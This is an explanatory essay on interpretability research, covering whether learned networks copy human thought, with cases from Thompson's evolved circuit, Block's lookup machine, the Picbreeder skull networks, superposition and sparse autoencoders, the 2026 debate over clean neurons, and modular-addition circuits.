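# Reading the internals of learned systems, and testing whether they copy human thought

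## What is designed, what is learned, and what mimicry means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends mostly on internal settings that an automatic procedure adjusts from examples. Engineers build such networks to recognise images, play games and write text. Because nobody writes the settings by hand, a network can work well even when its makers cannot explain how. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the numbers inside the network. A recurring question in their field is whether a network that behaves like a person, often after training on what people wrote or did, also works like a person on the inside.

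In the simplest kind of network, numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes h = f(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the incoming list x by a grid of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed function f to each result, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Before training, engineers choose the number of layers, their widths, and the function f. They also choose the training data and an objective, which is a formula that scores the network's output on each example. Training, rather than the engineers, sets the values in W and b, which start out as random numbers. A program works out how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times.

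The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the numbers h that the layers compute, change with each input. Looking inside a network mostly means recording activations and working out what they represent.

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers, often several thousand long. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer makes two additions to each list x. First, x becomes x + attention(x), where attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then the updated x becomes x + MLP(x), where the MLP is a small, simple network that works on one token at a time. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the total into a probability for each possible next token. Because every layer reads from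 the residual stream and adds its output back to it, a researcher can record or alter the stream at a known point between two layers.

The word "architecture" is used in two senses. Engineers use it for the layout they specify before training, the designed architecture. People also use it for the division of labour inside a trained network, its learned organisation. The same transformer layout develops one learned organisation when trained on chess games and another when trained on French novels, and nobody decides which layer should track the side to move or the gender of a noun. Training determines this organisation within limits set by the layout. For example, a network with forty layers can perform only forty layers' worth of consecutive steps before it must produce its next output.

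### A circuit that nobody drew

A system much smaller than a language model shows how much the result can differ from anything its designer had in mind. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) reported a circuit he produced by artificial evolution on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where its signals went. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or outside components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have periods about 100,000 times longer, and Thompson writes that many people thought the task was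 impossible under these conditions.

Thompson started from 50 random strings of bits. A program loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the string by how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from recombination and mutation, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be parents. The last unwanted spikes in the output disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson let the search run on to 5,000. The whole run took two to three weeks. He chose the hardware, the encoding and the scoring rule, which are the same kinds of decisions a network designer makes. The scoring rule took some care, because earlier experiments had failed with scores based only on whether the output was above or below the logic threshold.

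Thompson then traced the wiring back from the output pin and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any route by which they could affect it. Next he froze cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one frozen if performance held up. Thirty-two cells remained that he could not freeze without harm, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, although the wiring did not carry the value it computed anywhere. Thompson suspected that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

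Thompson points out that human engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise nobody could work out the design on paper. The evolutionary search had no such restriction, and its only criterion was the voltage at the output pin. The resulting circuit also depended on conditions that were not part of the task. It worked over the ten-degree temperature range it had evolved in, but its performance began to degrade outside that range. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

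Thompson's search and ordinary neural network training both select by behaviour, keeping whatever improves the score. Neither requires the result to have separable parts, or to have its important parts where the wiring diagram suggests they should be. They differ in that a neural network runs as software, so its weights give nearly the same results on any computer and it cannot rely on stray coupling between wires.

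### Same answers, different procedures

Even if training rewards only behaviour, that behaviour may not reveal what training produced. For example, two machines could add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One stores the answers to all 10,000 possible sums of two numbers, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 separately, and looks up the one it needs. The other uses the school method of adding the units, writing down the last digit, carrying 1 if the total reached ten, and then adding the tens. Both give the same answer to every sum, so someone who sees only questions and answers from this range cannot tell the machines apart, even after trying all 10,000.

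The machines still differ in measurable ways. The largest answer is 198, so each answer fits into eight bits and the table takes up 80,000 bits, while the carrying machine needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a short rule. An error in one table entry makes one sum wrong. If the carrying machine's stored fact 7 + 8 = 15 changes to 14, 199 sums go wrong, because 7 is above 8 in the units column in 100 sums and in the tens column in another 100, and 77 + 88 is in both groups. The table also has no entry for 147 + 38. Its builder would need a million entries to cover all numbers below 1,000, whereas the carrying machine repeats the same step on one more column.

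Separating them therefore takes a fault, an inventory or a question from outside the range, since more questions from inside it will not help. Researchers have similarly proved that, for some kinds of network, behaviour can fail to reveal mechanism.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block extended the table from sums to conversation to attack the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a team of programmers listing every string of sentences that could be typed in an hour-long conversation where at least one party makes sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. When the questioner types sentence A, a machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the questioner replies with C, the machine finds the strings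 that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It could keep this up for an hour on any topic, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every witty reply in advance.

Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, the machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to cover an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. That seems right as philosophy, but for someone examining an actual system, size is evidence. No language model can hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, so a model that copes with a wide range of unfamiliar conversations must be doing something more compact, though its behaviour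 does not reveal what. Block himself mentions a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, a 1960s program that impersonated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords.

Not everyone accepts Block's diagnosis. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the verdict on the machine should depend on the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. Whoever is right about intelligence, very different mechanisms can produce the same replies. Block also describes Martians who trade, publish and make films with us, and whose psychology turns out to differ from ours as one engineering solution differs from another. Denying them intelligence for that reason, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". So showing that a network works differently from people does not by itself show that it works badly.

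Cognitive scientists describe this distinction with terms from Zenon Pylyshyn. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* defines two systems as weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also follow the same algorithm and run it on the same basic operations. The table and the carrying machine are only weakly equivalent over the 10,000 sums.

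Pylyshyn calls the basic operations of a mind or a machine its "functional architecture", which is a third sense of "architecture". These operations are fixed and contain no further mental steps. The idea that a mind and a computer could share them rests on the view, set out in Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980), that both are physical systems whose behaviour follows rules over symbolic representations. Pylyshyn's chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) explains why the operations matter as well as the algorithm. A machine that keeps its symbols in a line on a tape cannot directly run a method that fetches an item by name. It can only mimic the fetch with a series of smaller steps. On Pylyshyn's account, the method then runs directly on the machine being mimicked, not on the tape machine.

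Psychologists cannot observe a person's mental algorithm directly, so they look for side effects of the processing, such as response times and errors. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a short list and then said whether a given item was on it. A search that stops when it finds the item gives the same answers as one that always runs to the end of the list. But if the search stops early, each extra item on the list should add only half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". Sternberg's volunteers slowed down equally for both, which fits the search that runs to the end. Pylyshyn cites research on children's subtraction in which apparently random mistakes made sense once the researchers assumed a large number of detailed sub-procedures and rules. He also notes that this sort of evidence can show that an apparently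 basic step has smaller steps inside it, but cannot show that the analysis has gone far enough.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, think that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence may be an unreasonable standard for comparing a computer with a brain. They rename it "hard" equivalence and judge that a transformer is unlikely to meet it and does not need to. They use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of problem-solving activity, including trial and revision, and feedback from the material at hand. Their measure suits questions about how a person or an AI agent goes about a long piece of work. It is too coarse to show whether a network adds by carrying, because two solvers could match on all seven features and still add differently. For that question, Pylyshyn's stricter standard is still the useful one, if only as the far end of a scale.

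### Copying, matching and converging

"Mimicking human thought" can mean two things. In output imitation, the system reproduces what people say or do, by whatever internal means. Block's machine would be the extreme case, since its programmers might fill it with the replies a particular aunt would give, and nothing in it would resemble her thinking. In a process match, the system's internal steps correspond to those of a person doing the same task. The carrying machine matches a schoolchild in this way, at least at the level of columns and carries.

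A process match does not show that the system copied anything. Anyone who adds column by column in base ten has to pass something from a full column to the next one. A network that trained only on correct sums might come to do the same because the problem pushes it that way, without a single worked example in its data. This is convergence, and it is the standing rival to copying as an explanation for any match. (A designer can also build the step in by hand, but then nobody needs to discover it.)

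*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes a small experiment that the psychologist Dawson published in 2022. He trained perceptrons, which are very simple networks, to estimate the chance of a reward from combinations of cues. They learned only from cues and rewards, without seeing people's answers. They did very poorly in one condition, where the reward was improbable and depended on one cue or the other being present, but not both. Human volunteers then learned to make the same kind of estimate, and they were more accurate in the conditions where the perceptrons had done better. Dawson proposed the perceptron as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. A shared ranking of a few conditions is weak evidence for that, since some conditions may be harder for almost any learner, but it does show that a human-like pattern can appear without human examples.

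Mimicry is much harder to judge in language models. Their training text contains people's answers and their explanations of how they got them, so a human-like step inside such a model could have come from the text, the problem, or both.

### Probes, ablation and interchange interventions

Researchers can read and change every internal number in a network, which they can't do with a person. They rely mainly on three techniques, and the two adding machines show how useful each one is.

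A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations h at one location, label each recording with the property, and fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum w·h + b with a cut-off. If the formula also works on inputs that were not used to fit it, the activations contain the property in a form that simple arithmetic can extract, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe given the two units digits of the sum to be looked up in the lookup table can detect a carry with perfect accuracy by adding the digits and checking whether the total exceeds 9, even though the table never carries. Researchers therefore compare probes with controls, such as the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the property is absent, since the activations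 may contain it in a form that the formula cannot capture.

Ablation means silencing a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, to see what changes. If a researcher removes the carry from units to tens in the carrying machine, 5,500 of the 10,000 sums stay correct and the other 4,500 come out exactly ten too low. Such a specific pattern is more informative than general damage, which shows that the system depended on the part but not what the part did. Cutting the power lead would also stop the adding. An ablation that causes no detectable damage can mislead too. When Thompson ablated cells by freezing them, the effect of some cells in the top-left corner was too small for his automatic test to detect, yet the circuit was noticeably worse once the program had frozen all of them. He had to finish the tests by hand, watching an oscilloscope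 for several minutes at a time. In a neural network, another component may also make up for the missing one.

An interchange intervention replaces some activations from one input with those from another, and compares the output with a prediction made beforehand. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain location in an adding network holds the carry. The researcher runs the network on 47 + 38, which has a carry, and on 21 + 16, which has none, then runs 47 + 38 again with the activations at that location taken from the 21 + 16 run. If the location holds only the carry, the answer should change from 85 to 75. If it holds the whole units total, so that 7 replaces 15, the answer should be 77. If it plays no part, the answer should stay at 85. Getting the predicted answer over many pairs of inputs is good evidence that the location carries that variable and that later steps use it, which is more than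 a probe or an ablation alone can show. However, the method tests only hypotheses that someone has proposed, and it can miss a variable that is spread over several locations. A swap may also create a combination of activations that no real input produces, and the network's response to it may have little to do with how it normally works.

Four questions are worth putting to any claim about what one of these techniques has found.

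1. Does the system use the structure? Probes cannot answer this, and ablations and interchange interventions often can.
2. Does the structure match the human procedure, or the designer's target? These are separate comparisons. Thompson's circuit did exactly what its designer asked, by means that no engineer would have drawn.
3. Could the system have taken the structure from human examples? That depends on what was in the training data, and no amount of looking at activations will settle it.
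4. Does the structure predict behaviour on new inputs? If a network really carries, column after column, it should cope with numbers longer than any in its training. If it has memorised a table, it should fail at the first number past the edge.

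## Two networks that draw the same picture

The two adding machines were imaginary, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a real pair of small neural networks. Both output the same picture of a skull, but they compute it in very different ways.

Both networks turn the position of a pixel into its colour. The input is the pixel's horizontal coordinate x, its vertical coordinate y and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²). The output is three numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel gives the whole picture, and since the network takes no other inputs, that picture shows everything it can do. A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and a researcher can plot its value at every pixel as a picture too. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to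 plot its outputs or neurons this completely.

### A bred skull and a trained skull

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the program made the next generation from the networks that drew them. It changed the networks' wiring as well as their weights, so large networks grew out of small ones. It chose each neuron's function from a list that included the sine and the bell-shaped Gaussian. A Gaussian has the same value for x and −x, so a neuron that receives x only through a Gaussian produces a symmetrical picture, and later neurons can build on that symmetry. There was no set target, so if a mutated egg looked like a teapot, the visitor could try to breed teapots instead. Most networks of this type produce shapeless blobs, yet visitors found thousands of interesting pictures.

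Evolved wiring is hard to compare with an ordinary layered network because it is irregular, with connections that skip ahead. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewrote the skull network in layers without changing what it computes, a step they call layerization. Wherever a connection skipped several layers, they added neurons that pass the value along unchanged. The original neurons kept their functions. The researchers then filled the same layout with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to give the evolved network's colour at every pixel. The trained skull looks the same as the evolved one. Layerization was necessary because gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull on the original evolved wiring.

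The two networks' neuron pictures look nothing alike. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists to the end. Only 24 of the pictures are new, and the rest are copies being passed to a later layer. Different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a patchwork of fine ripples and look little like a skull. Their left and right sides do not match in any of the 12 layers before the output, and only the last step makes them match.

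Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and redrew the skull at each value. Changing one weight in the evolved network makes the mouth taller or shorter without disturbing the rest. Changing another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves a recognisable skull. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way and almost always broke the symmetry. They chose the printed examples to show each network at its best, and published the complete set so readers can check their choice. These tests are better evidence than the neuron pictures because they show how each weight affects the output.

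Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network contains the same tidy parts spread over many neurons, where they would be visible only in combinations of neurons. They plotted the combinations along which the activations vary most, and they moved all the weights together in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still became distorted. They report the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, and the disorder remained when they trained networks that used only the standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

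### Fractured and entangled

They call this disorder a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured when the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces that each work in a different context, although a single piece could have worked in all of them. It is entangled when parts that should be independent interfere with one another. For example, the neurons that set a person's hair colour in an image generator might also alter the foliage in the background. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which each key ability exists once and does not disturb the others. The lookup table for sums is an extreme case of fracture without entanglement, since it stores every sum separately.

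Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a specific objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. They expect this to hurt a network's performance where examples are scarce, because a principle that exists only in local copies will not carry over to new cases. They also expect it to make further learning harder, since improving one copy does not improve the others.

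The experiment directly shows only that two networks can match on every possible input and still differ greatly inside, and that they can differ in how they respond to change. Kumar and colleagues, with some reservations, compare the evolved network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that learns to reproduce the brain's outputs. If one accepts the comparison, the network trained to draw the skull imitates the evolved network's output completely without matching its process at all.

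### From a skull to a language model

Human selection is the first complication in extending this result to large models. Picbreeder's visitors never saw the wiring, but they saw the effects of small changes to it, because every new image came from an altered parent. A network whose mutations wrecked the picture would have had few offspring worth choosing. Over many generations this favours networks that vary in ways people like, and Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research that found this in Picbreeder. So the weight test measures something the visitors had been selecting for, at least indirectly. Gradient descent was used only to match the finished picture, and nothing in that process favoured weights that could be altered without ruining the skull. Human selection may therefore explain much of why the Picbreeder network has neat controls for the mouth and eye.

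The fixed target also matters. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit evolved under a fixed scoring rule, and it ended up depending on cells with no connected path to the output, so evolution alone evidently does not produce tidy parts. Kumar and colleagues also expect fracture from evolutionary methods that pursue a single objective, and they leave open that gradient descent could avoid it if researchers used it differently. But the two skull networks differ in several ways at once, including human choice, the lack of a target and growth from a small network, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed.

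Large language models may also be better organised than the network trained to draw the skull. That network saw every pixel during training, so handling the left and right sides separately did not increase its error. A language model constantly has to process sentences it has not seen before, and a mechanism that works in many contexts will reduce its errors on more of them. This is an inference from how the networks are trained, not a measurement, and it is weakest for rare subjects, where Kumar and colleagues expect poor organisation.

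Their first example from a language model uses GPT-3, from 2020. They asked it how many things a person has who owns 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two questions. The answers don't establish this, because a single adding mechanism that received a wrong number from the sentence about birds would make the same mistake. An interchange intervention could distinguish the two explanations by moving the activations that hold a subtotal from the pencil question to the chicken question and checking whether the later layers still add correctly.

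Kumar and colleagues add that such lapses become rarer as models grow. They say this does not prove that the fracture has disappeared, because the network trained to draw the skull is fractured and still draws it without mistakes. They are right, but this means that good behaviour cannot count as evidence against the hypothesis. The evidence has to come from inside large models, and researchers disagree about what is there.

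### The cat-and-car neuron and superposition

The disagreement goes back to neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where one neuron responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the older reading, which is that the neuron just happened to represent two features, since cats and cars had nothing in common that would explain it, as far as anyone could tell.

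In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small artificial networks in which they could fully explain such neurons. In superposition, a feature can be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across several neurons, instead of having a neuron to itself. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles.

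Suppose a network has to represent three features, cat, car and tree, with two neurons, and gives them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only a cat is present, the activations are (1, 0). The total for cat is 1, and the other two totals are −0.5 and become zero, so all three readings are correct. If a cat and a car are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for cat and car are each about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But neither neuron represents a single feature, and cat and car share neurons even though they are not similar.

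A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this point in its title. Two features can lie diagonally across two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, looking at neurons one at a time will not reveal them. Researchers have therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list f = ReLU(Ax + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then tries to rebuild the original as x̂ = Df + c. In a common version, training adjusts A, b, D and c to make this quantity small:

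‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term grows when the rebuilt list is inaccurate. The second grows when many entries of f are active at once, and λ sets its weight. Each column of D is a candidate feature, which researchers name by looking at the inputs that make the corresponding entry of f large.

One problem is how much autoencoders lose when they rebuild a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting the rebuilt activations back into a language model at a single layer usually makes its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was for the autoencoders of 2024, but it shows that a readable list of features can be far from complete.

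The formula also does not determine a single answer. Training starts from random numbers, and two autoencoders that start from different ones can produce different lists of features for the same activations. If a feature appears in only one list, it is hard to argue that it is a basic unit of the network.

As a control, researchers trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, and again got features that looked interpretable, even though these networks had learned nothing. The text may already have the structure, and random layers may largely preserve it. Some features in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual summary scores often fail to separate them from the others. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford site, mentions the criticism that training autoencoders is more art than science, and the finding that they did worse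 than simple baselines on a test called AxBench.

So a feature with a convincing name may come from the data or the autoencoder rather than from the network. This makes the main tool for untangling networks less reliable, but it does not show that the networks are untangled.

### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped create the view he now rejects. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

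He went back to the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and asked what they might have in common. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes him as saying it was almost instantly obvious that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, while rounded shapes push it the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it too, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. The images that fail to activate the neuron make this explanation persuasive, because "V shape" implies which images should not activate it, whereas a word chosen only to fit the activating images might not.

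Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than a single neuron. He and his colleagues had found almost nothing they could interpret in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He reports that after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, neurons in the small versions should have mixed more unrelated things. Instead, he says, they represented broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has a separate neuron for each kind. This is the right sort of test, but the result still depends on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

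Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because the two signs may mean different things. About 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, roughly 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks the offshoots arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to neighbouring cases as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

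The 90 percent and the 1.7 percent that Cammarata's project at OpenAI reported in 2023 measure different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 1.7 percent is the share of GPT-2's neurons, 5,203 out of about 307,000, for which a short machine-written description captured more than half of the variation in activation. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 neurons sampled from the same model. The network has not changed since 2023, so the difference must come from the tools and the standard.

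IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a different rule. It breaks a neuron's responses into small conditions, groups them by similarity, and may then list causation and prepositions as two meanings of one neuron. Others doubted that the essay changes much. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models.

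### The tests that followed

In November 2026 Cammarata and four colleagues published a more technical companion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They also wrote a description of each neuron they tested, which another model used to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were right 95 percent of the time, but the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with any given neuron.

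A better test was to silence a neuron and replace its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. To do well on this test, a description has to capture what the rest of the network depends on, which is much more than a plausible label. Tigges and colleagues say that most neurons have one role or one dominant role but that some are "genuinely polysemantic", which is a weaker claim than the title of the earlier essay suggests.

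*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas earlier research mostly examined what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so readable neurons do not imply that each fact is stored in a separate place.

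In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction of a large model therefore means accounting for many more parts, even if each part is simple.

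Superposition may also occur in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026) expects this in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, because the residual stream has more need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata can be right about neurons while the geometry described by Elhage and colleagues still applies to the stream that connects them.

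### What would decide it

None of this refutes Kumar and colleagues, because a clean neuron is not the same as a unified concept. Suppose one neuron counts pencils and another counts chickens. Each is clean because it has only one job, but the network's concept of counting is fractured. Conversely, a feature in superposition could be unified if the network uses the same direction whenever the concept comes up. Cammarata's observation that larger models learn narrower neurons could even fit the fracture hypothesis. thezvi writes that Cammarata's account "pictures intelligence as brute force", with another neuron for each new concept. Whether that is fracture depends on whether the narrow neurons draw on shared ones in earlier layers.

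The question about neurons would be easier to settle if both sides agreed in advance on what counts as one concept. One person could write a description from half of a neuron's responses, and another could use it to predict the other half, including the weak activations. The hard cases should be near misses, such as a round-faced cat or a V-shaped object with no animal or car in sight, rather than random inputs. Repeating this procedure on random directions and on an untrained network would show how often people find a neat description where there is nothing to describe.

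According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a neuron that looks harmless alone may be part of something else when it fires with others. To test this, researchers would have to replace the values of thousands of neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions, then check whether the model still behaves the same on new inputs. To test for fracture, they would have to swap a count, a rule or some other shared quantity between contexts in a current model, for example from pencils to chickens and back. If the swaps work across many unrelated contexts, the model has one mechanism where the network trained to draw the skull had two.

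## Small networks that learn clock arithmetic

Modular addition is a small enough calculation for researchers to work out most of a trained network's method from its weights and activations. It is the arithmetic of a clock face. The numbers run from 0 to n − 1, and a sum that reaches n starts again from 0. On a 12-hour clock, with 0 in place of 12, 8 + 6 = 2, because 14 is one full round plus 2. Mathematicians call n the modulus and write "mod 12" after such a sum.

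A network for this task receives two numbers, scores every possible answer, and outputs the one with the highest score. The numbers are given as labels, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes after 6. The network replaces each label with a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings are learned along with the other weights, and after training they often lie on circles, like the hours on a dial.

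### Two ways to add on a circle

On such a circle, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle k × 360°/n. Researchers call k the frequency. With n = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are 30 degrees apart in their usual order. Other values of k can change the order. With k = 5, each number is 150 degrees further round than the one before, so the neighbours of 0 are 5 and 7.

The "clock" method adds the two angles. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the angle-addition formulas from school trigonometry:

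cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For 8 + 6 mod 12, 8 is at 240 degrees, the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, the point (−1, 0). The angle-addition formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point for 2 at 60 degrees. This is correct because 240 + 180 = 420, one full turn plus 60. To choose an answer, the network multiplies the coordinates of this point by those of each candidate c and adds the results, which gives c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is opposite 2 on the dial.

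The clock method has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, so this is awkward unless the attention step does it. The "pizza" method starts by taking the midpoint of the two points, which needs only addition. For 8 and 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). It lies at 210 degrees, and its distance from the centre is cos 30°, or 0.87. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is again 60 degrees and the answer 2. In general,

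midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If the first factor is negative, the midpoint moves to the opposite side of the centre, but doubling the angle cancels this because twice 180 degrees is a full turn. So each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name.

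A network can double the angle using absolute values, which are easy to build from the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 8 and 6, this gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 as the first coordinate, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.61 as the second. The result points to about 63 degrees instead of 60, but 2 is still the nearest candidate. Trained networks use a more complicated version with more terms.

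The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so later steps cannot distinguish the two sums, although the answers are 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is still very close to the centre, which shrinks every candidate answer's score.

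A second circle with a different frequency can help. With n = 59 and frequency k = 1, two numbers 29 places apart are almost opposite each other on the circle, and their midpoint is only 0.03 from the center. With k = 2, the same numbers are about 6 degrees apart, and their midpoint is more than 0.99 from the center.

The clock method benefits from several frequencies for a different reason. With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is off by one place scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher. If the network adds the scores from five circles with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer gets 5 and the answer one place off gets about −2.

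### How Nanda and colleagues found the method

Those five frequencies come from a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums mod 113 and tested it on the rest. When they broke the embeddings down into waves, only six frequencies had substantial strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency.

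To check that the network uses these frequencies, they also ran ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the prediction error, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 percent. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values predicted by the formula, which left the network's accuracy unchanged and raised its error by only 3 percent. These results are strong evidence that the answers depend on the sine and cosine of the summed angle, but weaker evidence about how the earlier steps produce them, which is the main subject of the later dispute.

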